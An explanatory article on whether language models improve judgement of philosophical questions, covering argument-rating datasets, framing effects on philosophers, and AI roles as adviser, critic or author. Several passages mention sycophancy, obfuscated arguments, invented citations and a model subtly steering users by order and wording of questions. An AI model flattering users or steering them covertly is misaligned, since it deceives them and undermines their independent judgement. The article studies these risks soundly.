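# Using AI to help people judge hard philosophical questions, and how to test whether it helps

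## Why philosophical judgement is hard to improve and hard to check

Language models are AI systems, trained on text, that generate answers, arguments and ratings of arguments in ordinary language. People now use them for philosophy. They ask for objections to a view or help in weighing one argument against another, and sometimes for a conclusion about what is right (ethics), how a rational agent should choose (decision theory) or what it takes to have a mind (philosophy of mind). Whether this helps is an open question and a hard one to study. A programmer can test a model's advice by running the program, but there is no comparable test for advice about free will.

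### Questions without an answer key

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions "conceptual" and gives two conditions for them. Nobody has realistic access to the ground truth, meaning an answer known independently of the person judging, and there is no method for finding it that most people accept. People can still make progress by considering and debating arguments.

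No experiment or calculation will tell us whether utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, is the best moral theory. But suppose Alice proposes the theory and Bob objects that it runs into trouble when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Bob has a fair point unless Alice has already dealt with this. If she limited the theory to finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant, and her opponents can see that as well as her allies.

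Cooper and colleagues contrast philosophical questions with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. When they wrote, nobody knew whether it was true, but mathematicians, unlike philosophers, agreed on what would count as an answer. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, 17 million lines long, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the intended statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. These checks didn't depend on anyone finding Alpöge convincing, and no comparable check exists for utilitarianism.

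Many real topics mix the two kinds of question. For example, whether a set of axioms for a voting system contradict one another is a mathematical question, but what properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual one. Planning for advanced AI also raises many conceptual questions, which is why the same group works on them. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that people have to rely heavily on argument when nobody can verify the answer in practice.

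### Validity, strength and verdict

"Judging" a conceptual question can mean at least three things: deciding whether a conclusion follows from its premises (validity), how strong an argument is, or which answer is right (the verdict). An example from Cooper and colleagues shows the difference. It concerns the old puzzle of whether a claim about what ought to be can follow from claims about what is. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises seem purely descriptive, but the conclusion is moral.

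The conclusion follows from the premises, meaning that it cannot be false if they are true, and one needs no opinion about morality or marriage to see this. Better judgement of validity means making fewer mistakes, and a computer can catch these mistakes once somebody has rewritten the argument in formal logic.

The strength of an objection is less clear-cut. One critic objects that Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". This sounds right but is worthless, because the premise only reports what she believes. Another critic objects to the premise that she is infallible, arguing that if all her beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is already a moral claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, three raters scored the strength of the first objection at 0, 0 and 0.1, and all three gave the second a 1.

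Logic checkers don't score the strength of objections. Judging strength better means seeing which part of an argument an objection targets and how much it weakens the argument, and the closest thing to an answer key is the judgement careful people reach after comparing their views. Cooper and colleagues, who collected a dataset of such ratings, describe one critique that raters came to rate as similarly strong while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. This is weak evidence because it is a single case among a handful of colleagues, and Cooper and colleagues say only that rating arguments reduces subjectivity without removing it.

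The verdict in this example concerns whether an "ought" can ever follow from an "is". Refuting the Aunt Dahlia argument doesn't settle that, because some other argument might succeed. Nobody can measure whether such verdicts are more often correct, so "better" has to mean meeting two weaker demands. A person's verdicts should not contradict each other, and they should not depend on things that person would call irrelevant. Meeting both demands doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are right, but failing either is a problem whatever the right answers are.

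Cooper and colleagues are betting that better assessment of arguments will lead to better verdicts. Their reason is that people typically reach philosophical conclusions through arguments. That seems true, but it doesn't show how well this method works.

### How steady experts are without help

Researchers can test whether irrelevant factors affect people's judgements without knowing which judgements are right. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman did this with the trolley problem. In the version they call Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to shove somebody into the boxcar's path. Philosophers dispute whether the two acts are morally alike, but presumably none of them thinks the answer depends on which story one reads first.

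Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave such pairs in varying order to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and non-academics. Respondents who saw Push first more often rated the two acts the same, because opinions of pushing are low and fairly stable, and considering it first lowers opinions of the switch. Philosophers shifted about as much as the other groups.

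Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about the Doctrine of Double Effect, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect. This is the standard explanation of why Push might be worse than Switch. Among philosophers, 62% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 46% after seeing Push first. The study also included a pair of cases about moral luck, in which a drunk driver hits either a tree or a girl. When the order of both pairs favoured endorsing the doctrine, 70% endorsed it, compared with 28% when the order of both favoured rejecting it. Even among those with a philosophy PhD and a competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman concluded that some of the philosophers were using their skill to find principles that fitted judgements they had already made for other reasons.

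In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the order effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some respondents got a gentler case, Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Half the respondents received instructions to reflect, consider arguments on both sides and imagine other ways of describing the case, and then had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This raised the median time on the opening case from 49 seconds to 98, but the order effect did not shrink. The table gives the share of respondents who rated the two cases the same.

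| Respondents | Switch first | Push or Drop first |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, outside academia | 53% | 68% |
| 2012, academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| 2012, philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| 2015, everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| 2015, everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| 2015, professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| 2015, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The ethics specialists look worse than their colleagues here, but the difference could easily be chance.

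Wording mattered even more than order. Some respondents read about a disease that would kill 800 people, and chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Others read the same options described by how many would die. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the text counted deaths and 32% when it counted people saved. For non-philosophers the figures were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' answers could be defended if they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had just as strong an effect on the next scenario each person saw, but those answers moved back towards an even split.

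One result from the 2012 study did not replicate. In 2015, philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect at nearly the same rate whichever case came first (59% and 62%). The more embarrassing finding, that the order of cases affects which principles people endorse, therefore rests mainly on the 2012 study.

Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* objects to the use of famous cases. Rini argues that philosophers who have taught the trolley problem for years should remember an answer, and the order in which they read the cases cannot change that memory. Those who shifted therefore probably had no settled view, and philosophers are not supposed to build theories on unsettled views. Rini adds that the 2012 shift on the principle involved only 42% of philosophers and 34% of ethics specialists. The 2015 data weaken this defence, because about 40% of the philosophers said they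 already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and Double Effect, and they shifted no less than the rest. Perhaps many of them were reluctant to admit to wavering in a professional survey, or were wrong about how stable their opinions were, and being wrong about that would itself be worrying.

A later study points to a small benefit from expertise. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, framing influenced both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. But in one case, about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, the choice between "saved" and "killed" had a clear effect only on the laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann find little reassurance in this, because nobody can tell by reflection alone which cases expertise will cover.

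Philosophers can be good at reasoning and still reach unstable verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier work in which philosophers did better than others on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments. Missing feedback may be part of the reason their verdicts are unstable. An ethicist who misjudges a trolley problem gets no clear sign of the mistake, as a chess player does by losing a game. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020) argue in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* that moral expertise is unlikely to reach a high standard without feedback.

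A vote among experts could stand in for the answer key, but philosophers agree much more on some questions than on others. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed. In ethics, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% towards deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% towards consequentialism, the family that includes utilitarianism; some chose more than one. On the mind, 52% favoured physicalism and 32% rejected it. On free will, 59% favoured the view that it is compatible with determinism. About 80% agreed that there is an external world and that we can know about it.

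Newcomb's problem, from decision theory, is an example of such a split. A closed box holds either a million dollars or nothing, and an open box beside it holds a thousand. You can take the closed box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. In the survey, 31% said to take one box, 39% said to take both, and the rest gave some other answer. Whichever of the two is right, at least 31% of these professionals chose the wrong one.

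These disagreements also don't seem to be shrinking quickly. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points. These are net changes, so people who changed their minds in opposite directions cancel out. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and they do not present the majority views in their survey as a guide to it.

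### Improvement and persuasion

Suppose someone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem spends an hour with a language model and comes away convinced that one should take only the closed box. The model may have found a real flaw in the person's reasoning, or it may have presented a fluent case for one side and left out the reply. Either way, the person has a new view, can give reasons for it, and feels that the matter has become clearer. Without an answer key, they may be unable to tell whether the model improved their judgement or merely persuaded them.

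Cooper and colleagues give an example that supports this worry. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave the worthless complaint about Aunt Dahlia's belief 0.9 out of 1 for strength, with a page of orderly reasons. A reader who had not seen the human scores might well have agreed. They also mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy, and obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are too well hidden for a judge to find. They suspect that obfuscated arguments are at least as much of a problem in philosophy as elsewhere.

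Introspection is a poor safeguard against being swayed by how a question is presented. In the trolley studies, the order of two short stories influenced professional ethicists, including those who reported stable opinions. A model that chooses the order, wording and emphasis of a whole conversation has many more ways to influence them. This is an inference, since the studies involved no AI, but it is enough to make a user's report that the AI helped weak evidence that it did.

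Testing whether AI helps therefore requires comparing aided judges, who decide with the AI's assistance, with unaided judges, who are similar people deciding without it. This comparison can show that the help changed people's answers, but showing that it improved them requires a further standard. It also matters how people came to change their answers. One way is deference, which means adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it, without assessing the reasons. Deference can be sensible, as when a patient defers to a doctor, but doctors have track records, and no adviser has a checkable track record on conceptual questions. Experiments can at least measure how readily people defer.

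All this suggests that the first step is to choose what to ask the AI for, since asking for objections leaves more of the judging to the person than asking for the answer. The second is to check the AI wherever some standard exists, by comparing its output with expert ratings of arguments, having philosophers grade it blind, and testing its logic and consistency by computer. An AI that passes can then be used on open questions, preferably with the case for each side presented and the user watching for signs of steering. Sceptics will still want a trial that compares people with and without AI help, and it has to use questions with known answers so that the results can be scored. The last step is to work out how far success on those questions justifies trust on questions that nobody can grade.

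## Choosing what to ask the machine to do

Someone who can't decide what to do in Newcomb's problem could ask a language model for the answer, or for a finished paper on the problem. They could also ask it for questions to think about, papers to read, or objections to an argument they have drafted. These requests leave the person with very different amounts of judging to do.

People disagree about the problem because evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices. Evidential decision theory rates an act by what you should expect on learning that you had done it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Taking only the closed box is then strong evidence that the million is inside, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the closed one is empty, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.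 Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box, and does so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it causes. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000 either way, so this theory recommends taking both.

| Role of the AI | What it might produce | What the person still has to judge |
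|---|---|---|
| Adviser | "Since you accept evidential decision theory, take one box" | Whether to accept that theory |
| Questioner | "Would you choose differently if the predictor were right only 51% of the time?" | The answer, and whether the question matters |
| Literature searcher | An overview of the debate with a reading list | What to read and which arguments are good |
| Critic | An objection to the person's case for taking both: people who take one box end up richer | Whether the objection works |
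| Author | A paper defending a new decision theory | Every step, and whether the paper is worth reading at all |

### Advice and questions

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that takes a person's moral principles as input, gathers the relevant facts and recommends the option that best fits those principles. In the paper's modest examples, someone who cares about animal welfare wants a suitable restaurant, and someone who cares about the environment wants to know which bin's contents go to a recycling plant. The argument for such an adviser is that people often fall short of their own standards because of passing emotions or a lack of time or information.

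Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imagined judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth's observer gives everyone the same answer, while the adviser gives only conditional answers, telling people what they ought to do if they hold certain principles. It could also rank several options. If people have never put their principles into words, it could question them and work out rules from their replies.

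Conditional advice is most useful when the principle is settled and the facts are hard to collect. In Newcomb's problem, however, the facts are all given and people disagree about the principle. An adviser that asks which decision theory you accept, and then reports what the theory implies, tells you only what you could have worked out yourself. It could instead infer your theory from your reactions to other cases, but the trolley studies suggest that those reactions may depend on which case came first. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* raises a related objection, which is that people's values change and people often don't hold them explicitly. If the adviser gets someone's principles wrong, a person who sees only the recommendation has little chance of noticing.

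In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a "Socratic assistant" that would leave the final judgment to the user. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* describes an expanded version, SocrAI, which would continually question users about their moral beliefs so that they learn to check facts, define their terms, reason validly and assess whether a view is ethically defensible. Users would get practice at judging, which they don't get from an adviser's recommendation.

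Neutrality is hard to maintain, though. According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to evaluate whether a user's judgement is ethically plausible. They intend it to do this neutrally, but any standard of plausibility excludes some moral views. Even simple questions can favour one answer. "What would a friend who could see inside the closed box advise?" favours taking both boxes, since the friend would recommend both whatever she saw, while "Which kind of person walks away richer?" favours taking one. An assistant that asked only one of these questions would push the user towards an answer without stating it, and the user might well feel they had reached it alone.

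### Searching the literature

An AI can search the literature for philosophers' arguments instead of making its own. *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (Himmelreich and Meyer, February 2026) introduced PhilLit, a tool that runs on Anthropic's model Claude and searches academic databases, including PhilPapers and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It produces an annotated bibliography and an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words, organised around the main positions. A review costs roughly $9 to $13 for users who pay by usage. Himmelreich and Meyer intend the overview as a starting point for reading, and don't want people to paste it into their papers.

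Himmelreich and Meyer built PhilLit partly because general-purpose research tools invent citations. PhilLit compares each bibliographic detail, such as the author, year or page range, with database records and deletes whatever it can't confirm. This should ensure that the cited papers exist, but not that the overview describes them correctly or that nothing important is missing. Himmelreich and Meyer say they don't know how well PhilLit does on these counts. When they wrote, they were still recruiting philosophers for two studies that would test the tool on topics the participants knew well.

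Omissions are probably the worst danger for a newcomer. One of the best-known objections to evidential decision theory is an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless, but an inherited lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking would then be evidence of cancer without causing it, and most people think this is no reason to quit. A newcomer whose overview of Newcomb's problem left out this case wouldn't know it was missing.

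People who delegate the search may also lose something when the tool works well. RAND's *In Defense of Drudgery* (2025) argues that researchers who do their own searching learn skills and come across things they weren't looking for. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, commenting on PhilLit, said he loves writing and discussing philosophy but not trawling through the literature, and would happily give part of that job to a capable AI. That seems reasonable for someone who already knows the field. A student has more to lose, because students learn what is worth finding partly by searching.

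### Finding objections

Philosophers already find objections by talking to other philosophers. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 philosophers from 14 American departments about how they work and whether language models help. Interviewees with little experience of the models tried GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, during the interview. A few saw a use for models in teaching undergraduates or getting acquainted with a topic, but none was convinced that the models could reliably help with serious thinking.

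They complained that the models avoided taking positions, and one philosopher called the models "cowardly". They also said that the models apologised effusively when challenged but didn't deal with the challenge, and that trivial changes in the prompt changed the answers. The models never asked anything back, so a conversation with one felt like conducting an interview.

Ye and colleagues trace these faults to a lack of "selfhood", meaning stable views and memory, and a lack of "initiative", meaning aims other than the user's. They propose three kinds of AI critic. An Interlocutor would have both qualities, defending its own positions and pursuing its own questions. A Monitor would have initiative but no fixed views, and would interrupt a writer with alternatives and awkward questions about method. A Respondent would react to whatever the user wrote from a particular set of views. It would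 keep these views between conversations but could revise them for good reasons. For Newcomb's problem, it might be a causal decision theorist that responds to your defence of taking one box.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so the complaints about quality may be out of date. Interviews also can't show whether a tool improves anyone's judgement. The complaint about initiative is less dated, since the newsletter Humane Ingenuity still described Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as mostly "answer-machines" in February 2026.

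A bad objection from an AI critic usually does limited harm, because the person can read it and reject it. If the critic objects that nobody could predict people's choices as reliably as Newcomb's problem requires, a careful reader will see that the problem stipulates a reliable predictor. The greater risk is that the critic finds only weak objections. Someone who asks for the best case against their view and gets five points that are easy to answer may conclude that the view is sound. One remedy is debate, in which two AI advocates argue for opposite answers and each has a reason to expose what the other leaves out.

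### Writing the philosophy

In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" of a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, so a human expert still did much of the judging. Later that month the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content, as Daily Nous reported in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. *Ethics* had already ruled out AI authors and co-authors, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*.

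Schwitzgebel had argued for such bans in a July blog post, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but says readers lack the time and expertise to check every argument in full. They need evidence about the quality of the evidence, such as the fact that an expert chose the words. He doesn't think an expert's approval of an AI's draft is a good substitute, because people reading a finished text tend to let approximate words pass, and experts choosing their own words are sensitive to more than they can list. He adds that he isn't calling for a blanket rejection of AI in philosophical writing.

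Some replies on Daily Nous concern journals. Dale E. Miller suggested that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. Another commenter answered that published papers vary widely even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more than any referee. Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of expert wording, but pointed out that no public method can verify who wrote a text. A ban would therefore depend on authors' honesty and editors' hunches. This is a good objection to the ban, but it doesn't undermine Schwitzgebel's reasoning.

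Matthew Braham asked whether an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also not be worth reading. The question is no longer hypothetical, since Alpöge found the November proof with Claude. But computers checked that proof, which gave readers a better reason to trust it than an expert's authorship gives them to trust a philosophy paper. No program can check a thirty-page defence of taking one box in Newcomb's problem that way, so Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest on conceptual questions. It depends on his premise that human experts think better than language models, an empirical claim that could stop being true.

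### Do philosophers have a duty to use AI?

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros think that philosophers should welcome most of these roles. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, describe six kinds of tool: ones that recommend reading and ideas, summarise literature, map how positions relate, simulate a philosopher or school, translate arguments into logic, and draw out consequences. They compare the possible effect on philosophy to that of writing. Their argument has six premises:

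1. Philosophers with suitable AI tools would be significantly better at finding alternatives to their positions, finding literature, detecting errors, having new thoughts, asking worthwhile questions and justifying claims.
2. If so, they would be significantly more likely to reach philosophical truths, or to get further towards them.
3. Philosophy progresses when philosophers do either of these things.
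4. AI will probably be good enough to help significantly within a decade.
5. It will probably be much less useful unless philosophers help to develop it and theorise about it.
6. Philosophers should put effort into a method in proportion to how much progress it can bring, at least insofar as they should be doing philosophy at all.

Clay and Ontiveros conclude that philosophers should put significant effort into developing and theorising about these tools now, and use them as soon as they are available.

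The claim that the tools would make philosophers better at their work is close to true by definition, because Clay and Ontiveros use "philosophically relevant AI" to mean AI that can significantly assist philosophers in such ways. The definition doesn't show that actual systems fit it. Their evidence for that, from 2023, is the general progress of AI, the growth of computing power and the forecasts of AI researchers. AI has kept improving since then, but Himmelreich and Meyer wrote in 2026 that nobody knows how much better it has become at the tasks philosophers use it for.

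Better work brings people closer to the truth more reliably on some tasks than on others. Finding errors and overlooked alternatives should help. "Justifying claims" helps only in Clay and Ontiveros's strict sense, in which an argument justifies a conclusion to the extent that it makes the conclusion more likely to be true. A tool that found impressive arguments for whatever its user already believed would feel just as helpful. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that some philosophers already use their skill to defend what they already believe, and AI could make this much easier.

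P.D. Magnus doubts that ending up with a true belief is enough. In *Offloading to AI Means Not Doing Philosophy* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Magnus describes often starting a paper with a conclusion in mind and losing faith in it while spelling out the argument. Someone who writes a prompt and lets a model fill in the details skips the work that could change their mind. Magnus thinks summaries have a similar problem, because even after perhaps a dozen readings of Descartes' *Meditations* there is usually something new to notice, and a summary would hide it. Magnus takes from John Stuart Mill the view that truths people hold without understanding what supports them are little more than words.

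In the discussion of PhilLit, David Wallace replied to a similar complaint by saying that whether to use AI depends on what philosophical research is for. He said people shouldn't use it if the point is to become a better person, but if the point is to increase collective understanding, they should judge it by results, as they would in cancer research. A commenter called this a false choice, arguing that in philosophy collective understanding depends on people becoming intellectually better. For someone who wants to judge Newcomb's problem well, Magnus's argument counts heavily against asking a model for an essay, but much less against asking for objections to an essay they have already written, since they have already done the exploring.

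Daniel Kaufman rejects the idea of progress behind the third premise. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a post on Brian Leiter's blog Leiter Reports, he argues that philosophers have credibly disagreed about every significant question for millennia and will never assemble a "pile of truths". He says philosophy is closer to literature. It expresses a particular person's outlook, it happens in conversation with other people, and much of it concerns things like beauty and obligation, which in his view presuppose feelings that AI lacks.

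One commenter answered that this is a selection effect, because questions leave philosophy once scientists can answer them, as happened with whether matter consists of atoms. A.B. Jimenez-Cordero replied that even where philosophers don't agree on an answer, they learn which arguments fail and why, and that AI should be good at working through the many combinations of views and objections. This reply fits Newcomb's problem better, because philosophers still disagree about which boxes to take but know fairly exactly which step in the reasoning each side rejects. Clay and Ontiveros's definition of progress includes intermediate steps like this.

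The last two premises are easier to accept. Somebody has to check whether one claim supports another, and philosophers are the obvious people to do it. The duty is also mild, since it falls on the profession as a whole, gives way to more urgent duties, and lapses once enough people are doing the work. But "as soon as it is available" is too early, because a tool can be available long before anyone has shown that it helps.

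Clay and Ontiveros also hope that AI will bring philosophers closer to consensus, which they treat as a sign of truth if people reach it for the right reasons. But if most philosophers consulted the same two or three models, their agreement might reflect the tendencies of those models, and would be much weaker evidence than agreement among people who had thought separately.

### Checkable steps and human intuitions

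In 2024 the research group AI Impacts ran a competition with $25,000 in prizes for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy. Cotton-Barratt explains in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* that the worry behind it was that AI might become good at clever actions before wise ones. He defines wisdom roughly as thinking that avoids large-scale errors, and philosophy as using thought to look for answers that nobody can observe. The organisers hoped to prevent both people and AI systems from making practical mistakes with philosophical roots, such as a wrong decision about the rights of AI systems.

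The competition drew 90 entries. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* lists four main prizes:

- Rudolf Laine ($7,000) argued that much of wisdom consists of the stored results of past experience, as opposed to solutions that people work out on the spot.
- Thane Ruthenis ($6,000) defined philosophy as finding new ways to divide reality into domains that people can study separately.
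- Chris Leong ($4,000) compared ways of training a wise AI adviser, such as having it imitate people with a reputation for wisdom.
- Gabriel Recchia ($3,000) proposed building datasets for skills like detecting errors and spotting misleading statements.

Two of the judges warned people to read Ruthenis's essay very critically. Andreas Stuhlmüller, one of the judges, wanted entries to advance the concepts, reason soundly and connect with experiments or working systems. He estimated that the average essay did between one and one and a half of these three things. The philosopher David Manley, also a judge, was more impressed by the practical ideas for helping people think. Chappell, for example, won a runner-up prize for proposing a map of the philosophical literature that shows which objections nobody has answered. Manley points out that a system doesn't need to be wise to draw such a map.

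Oscar Delaney won a runner-up prize for questioning the aim of the competition. *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* defines wisdom as the ability to form good views by intuition. Delaney compares it to a network in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The network, trained on vast numbers of games, picks out promising moves almost instantly, but its output includes no reasons for them. A separate search then works through how the game might continue, and Delaney would rather have AI that resembles this search. A "Peter Singer AI", named after the utilitarian philosopher, would start from widely shared moral intuitions and derive their consequences in steps people can check, whereas a "Dalai Lama AI" would offer insights people had to take on trust. Delaney thinks that, at least for now, people should keep supplying the intuitions and making the overall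 moral judgement.

On Newcomb's problem, such an AI would set out what each decision theory implies for the boxes, for the smoker and for other cases, and the person would decide which implications they could not accept. This seems a good division of labour, but it has two weak points. First, it requires that the steps the AI shows are the ones that produced its conclusion. Delaney notes that people often invent reasons for their intuitions afterwards, and simply stipulates that developers would train the AI to report its reasoning truthfully. Second, it depends on human intuitions. The trolley studies showed how unsteady those can be, and careful reasoning from an unsteady intuition doesn't make the conclusion any more reliable. The AI could help by presenting the same cases in several orders and wordings, so that people can see whether an intuition changes before they rely on it.

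## Testing whether the machine can tell good arguments from bad

An AI critic is useful only if it can tell a serious objection from one that merely sounds serious. An AI that chooses readings or asks questions needs the same ability to pick out the considerations that matter. Cooper and colleagues built the LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset to test this ability by comparing a model's ratings of arguments with those of human experts.

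### Rating arguments instead of verdicts

Each item in LMCA pairs a position text, which states or defends a view, with a critique that attacks it. Raters judge how much damage the critique does and don't have to decide whether the view is true. Cooper and colleagues think people can agree more easily on the damage than on the truth of the view. They point out that few big philosophical debates have ended, but both sides usually accept that certain arguments are important, which is why philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments.

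In September 2025, the dataset contained 951 critiques of 442 position texts. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Many of the positions come from books, blogs, magazines and student coursework. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find hard cases, the team had models generate many critiques, asked its best AI judges to rate them, and picked some on which the judges disagreed. In the release note *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the team called an early version "half-baked" but very good by the standards of AI datasets.

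By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. The scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a leaderboard of AI models, come from this larger version. The paper's results all come from the smaller one.

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. For example, one position text defends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it supposedly lets them be honest without thinking strategically. One critique gives a counterexample: Alice likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose but fears that B might beat A, she should vote for A alone, which requires thinking strategically. Emery Cooper, the main rater, scored this critique as follows:

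| Dimension | What the rater judges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 0.50 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0.67 |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique asserts is true | 1.00 |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down the meaning | 1.00 |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument | 0.00 |
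| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one point | 1.00 |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | 0.35 |

Centrality times strength is roughly the share of your confidence in the position that the critique should remove, if you found the position convincing to begin with. The product for Alice's case is about 0.34, so it should remove about a third. Raters start from this product when they choose the overall score, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. A perfect refutation in a rambling text full of mistakes might get an overall score of only 0.5.

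Raters often give different centrality and strength scores whose product is about the same. Another rater gave the same critique 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength, and also gave it 0.35 overall. The critique can be read as refuting a minor claim or as weakening a more central one, and Cooper and colleagues don't try to settle which reading is right.

The instructions also have raters give no credit for some things that make an argument persuasive without making it good. "Most philosophers think dualism is false" has a strength of 0 as an objection to dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, because it appeals to authority and gives no reason. "The position does not justify its claims" generally gets 0 as well, unless the critic says which claims are unjustified and why. A confident tone doesn't raise the score. Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers correctness but usually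 not strength. This suits someone looking for objections, who can still use one good point among nine bad ones.

A short item takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Raters don't see where a critique came from or how others scored it until they have entered their own scores. If the scores are far apart, the raters discuss them, and anyone who overlooked something can add a revised rating with a reason. The original rating stays on record.

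### Measuring a model's error

Cooper and colleagues summarise the difference between a model's ratings and a human's in a single number, the weighted loss. A loss of 0 means the two match perfectly. The formula is:

loss = 0.5|O − O′| + 0.2|CS − C′S′| + 0.1|L − L′| + 0.1|R − R′| + 0.05|D − D′| + 0.05|I − I′|

O stands for the overall score, C for centrality, S for strength, L for clarity, R for correctness, D for dead weight and I for single issue. Plain letters are the human's ratings, and primed letters are the model's. If the human rated the critique's clarity below 0.5, only overall score and clarity count, each with half the weight, because someone who can't tell what a critique means can't sensibly rate its other qualities.

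As an example, the table compares Cooper's and Claude Opus 4's ratings of the worthless complaint about Aunt Dahlia's belief.

| Rating | Cooper | Claude Opus 4 | Difference | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
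| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 0.73 |

This was one of the model's largest mistakes. Its average loss across the dataset was 0.242, compared with 0.211 for OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model in the paper. The choice of human rater hardly affects this result, since the model's loss against the other two people who rated this critique would have been 0.71 and 0.69. By the same formula, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings of the critique differ from Cooper's by only 0.02.

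Claude Opus 4 came close to the right answer. Its explanation correctly states that the premise describes what somebody believes, but then says that the content of the belief "smuggles in" a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion with little reasoning. Putting worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

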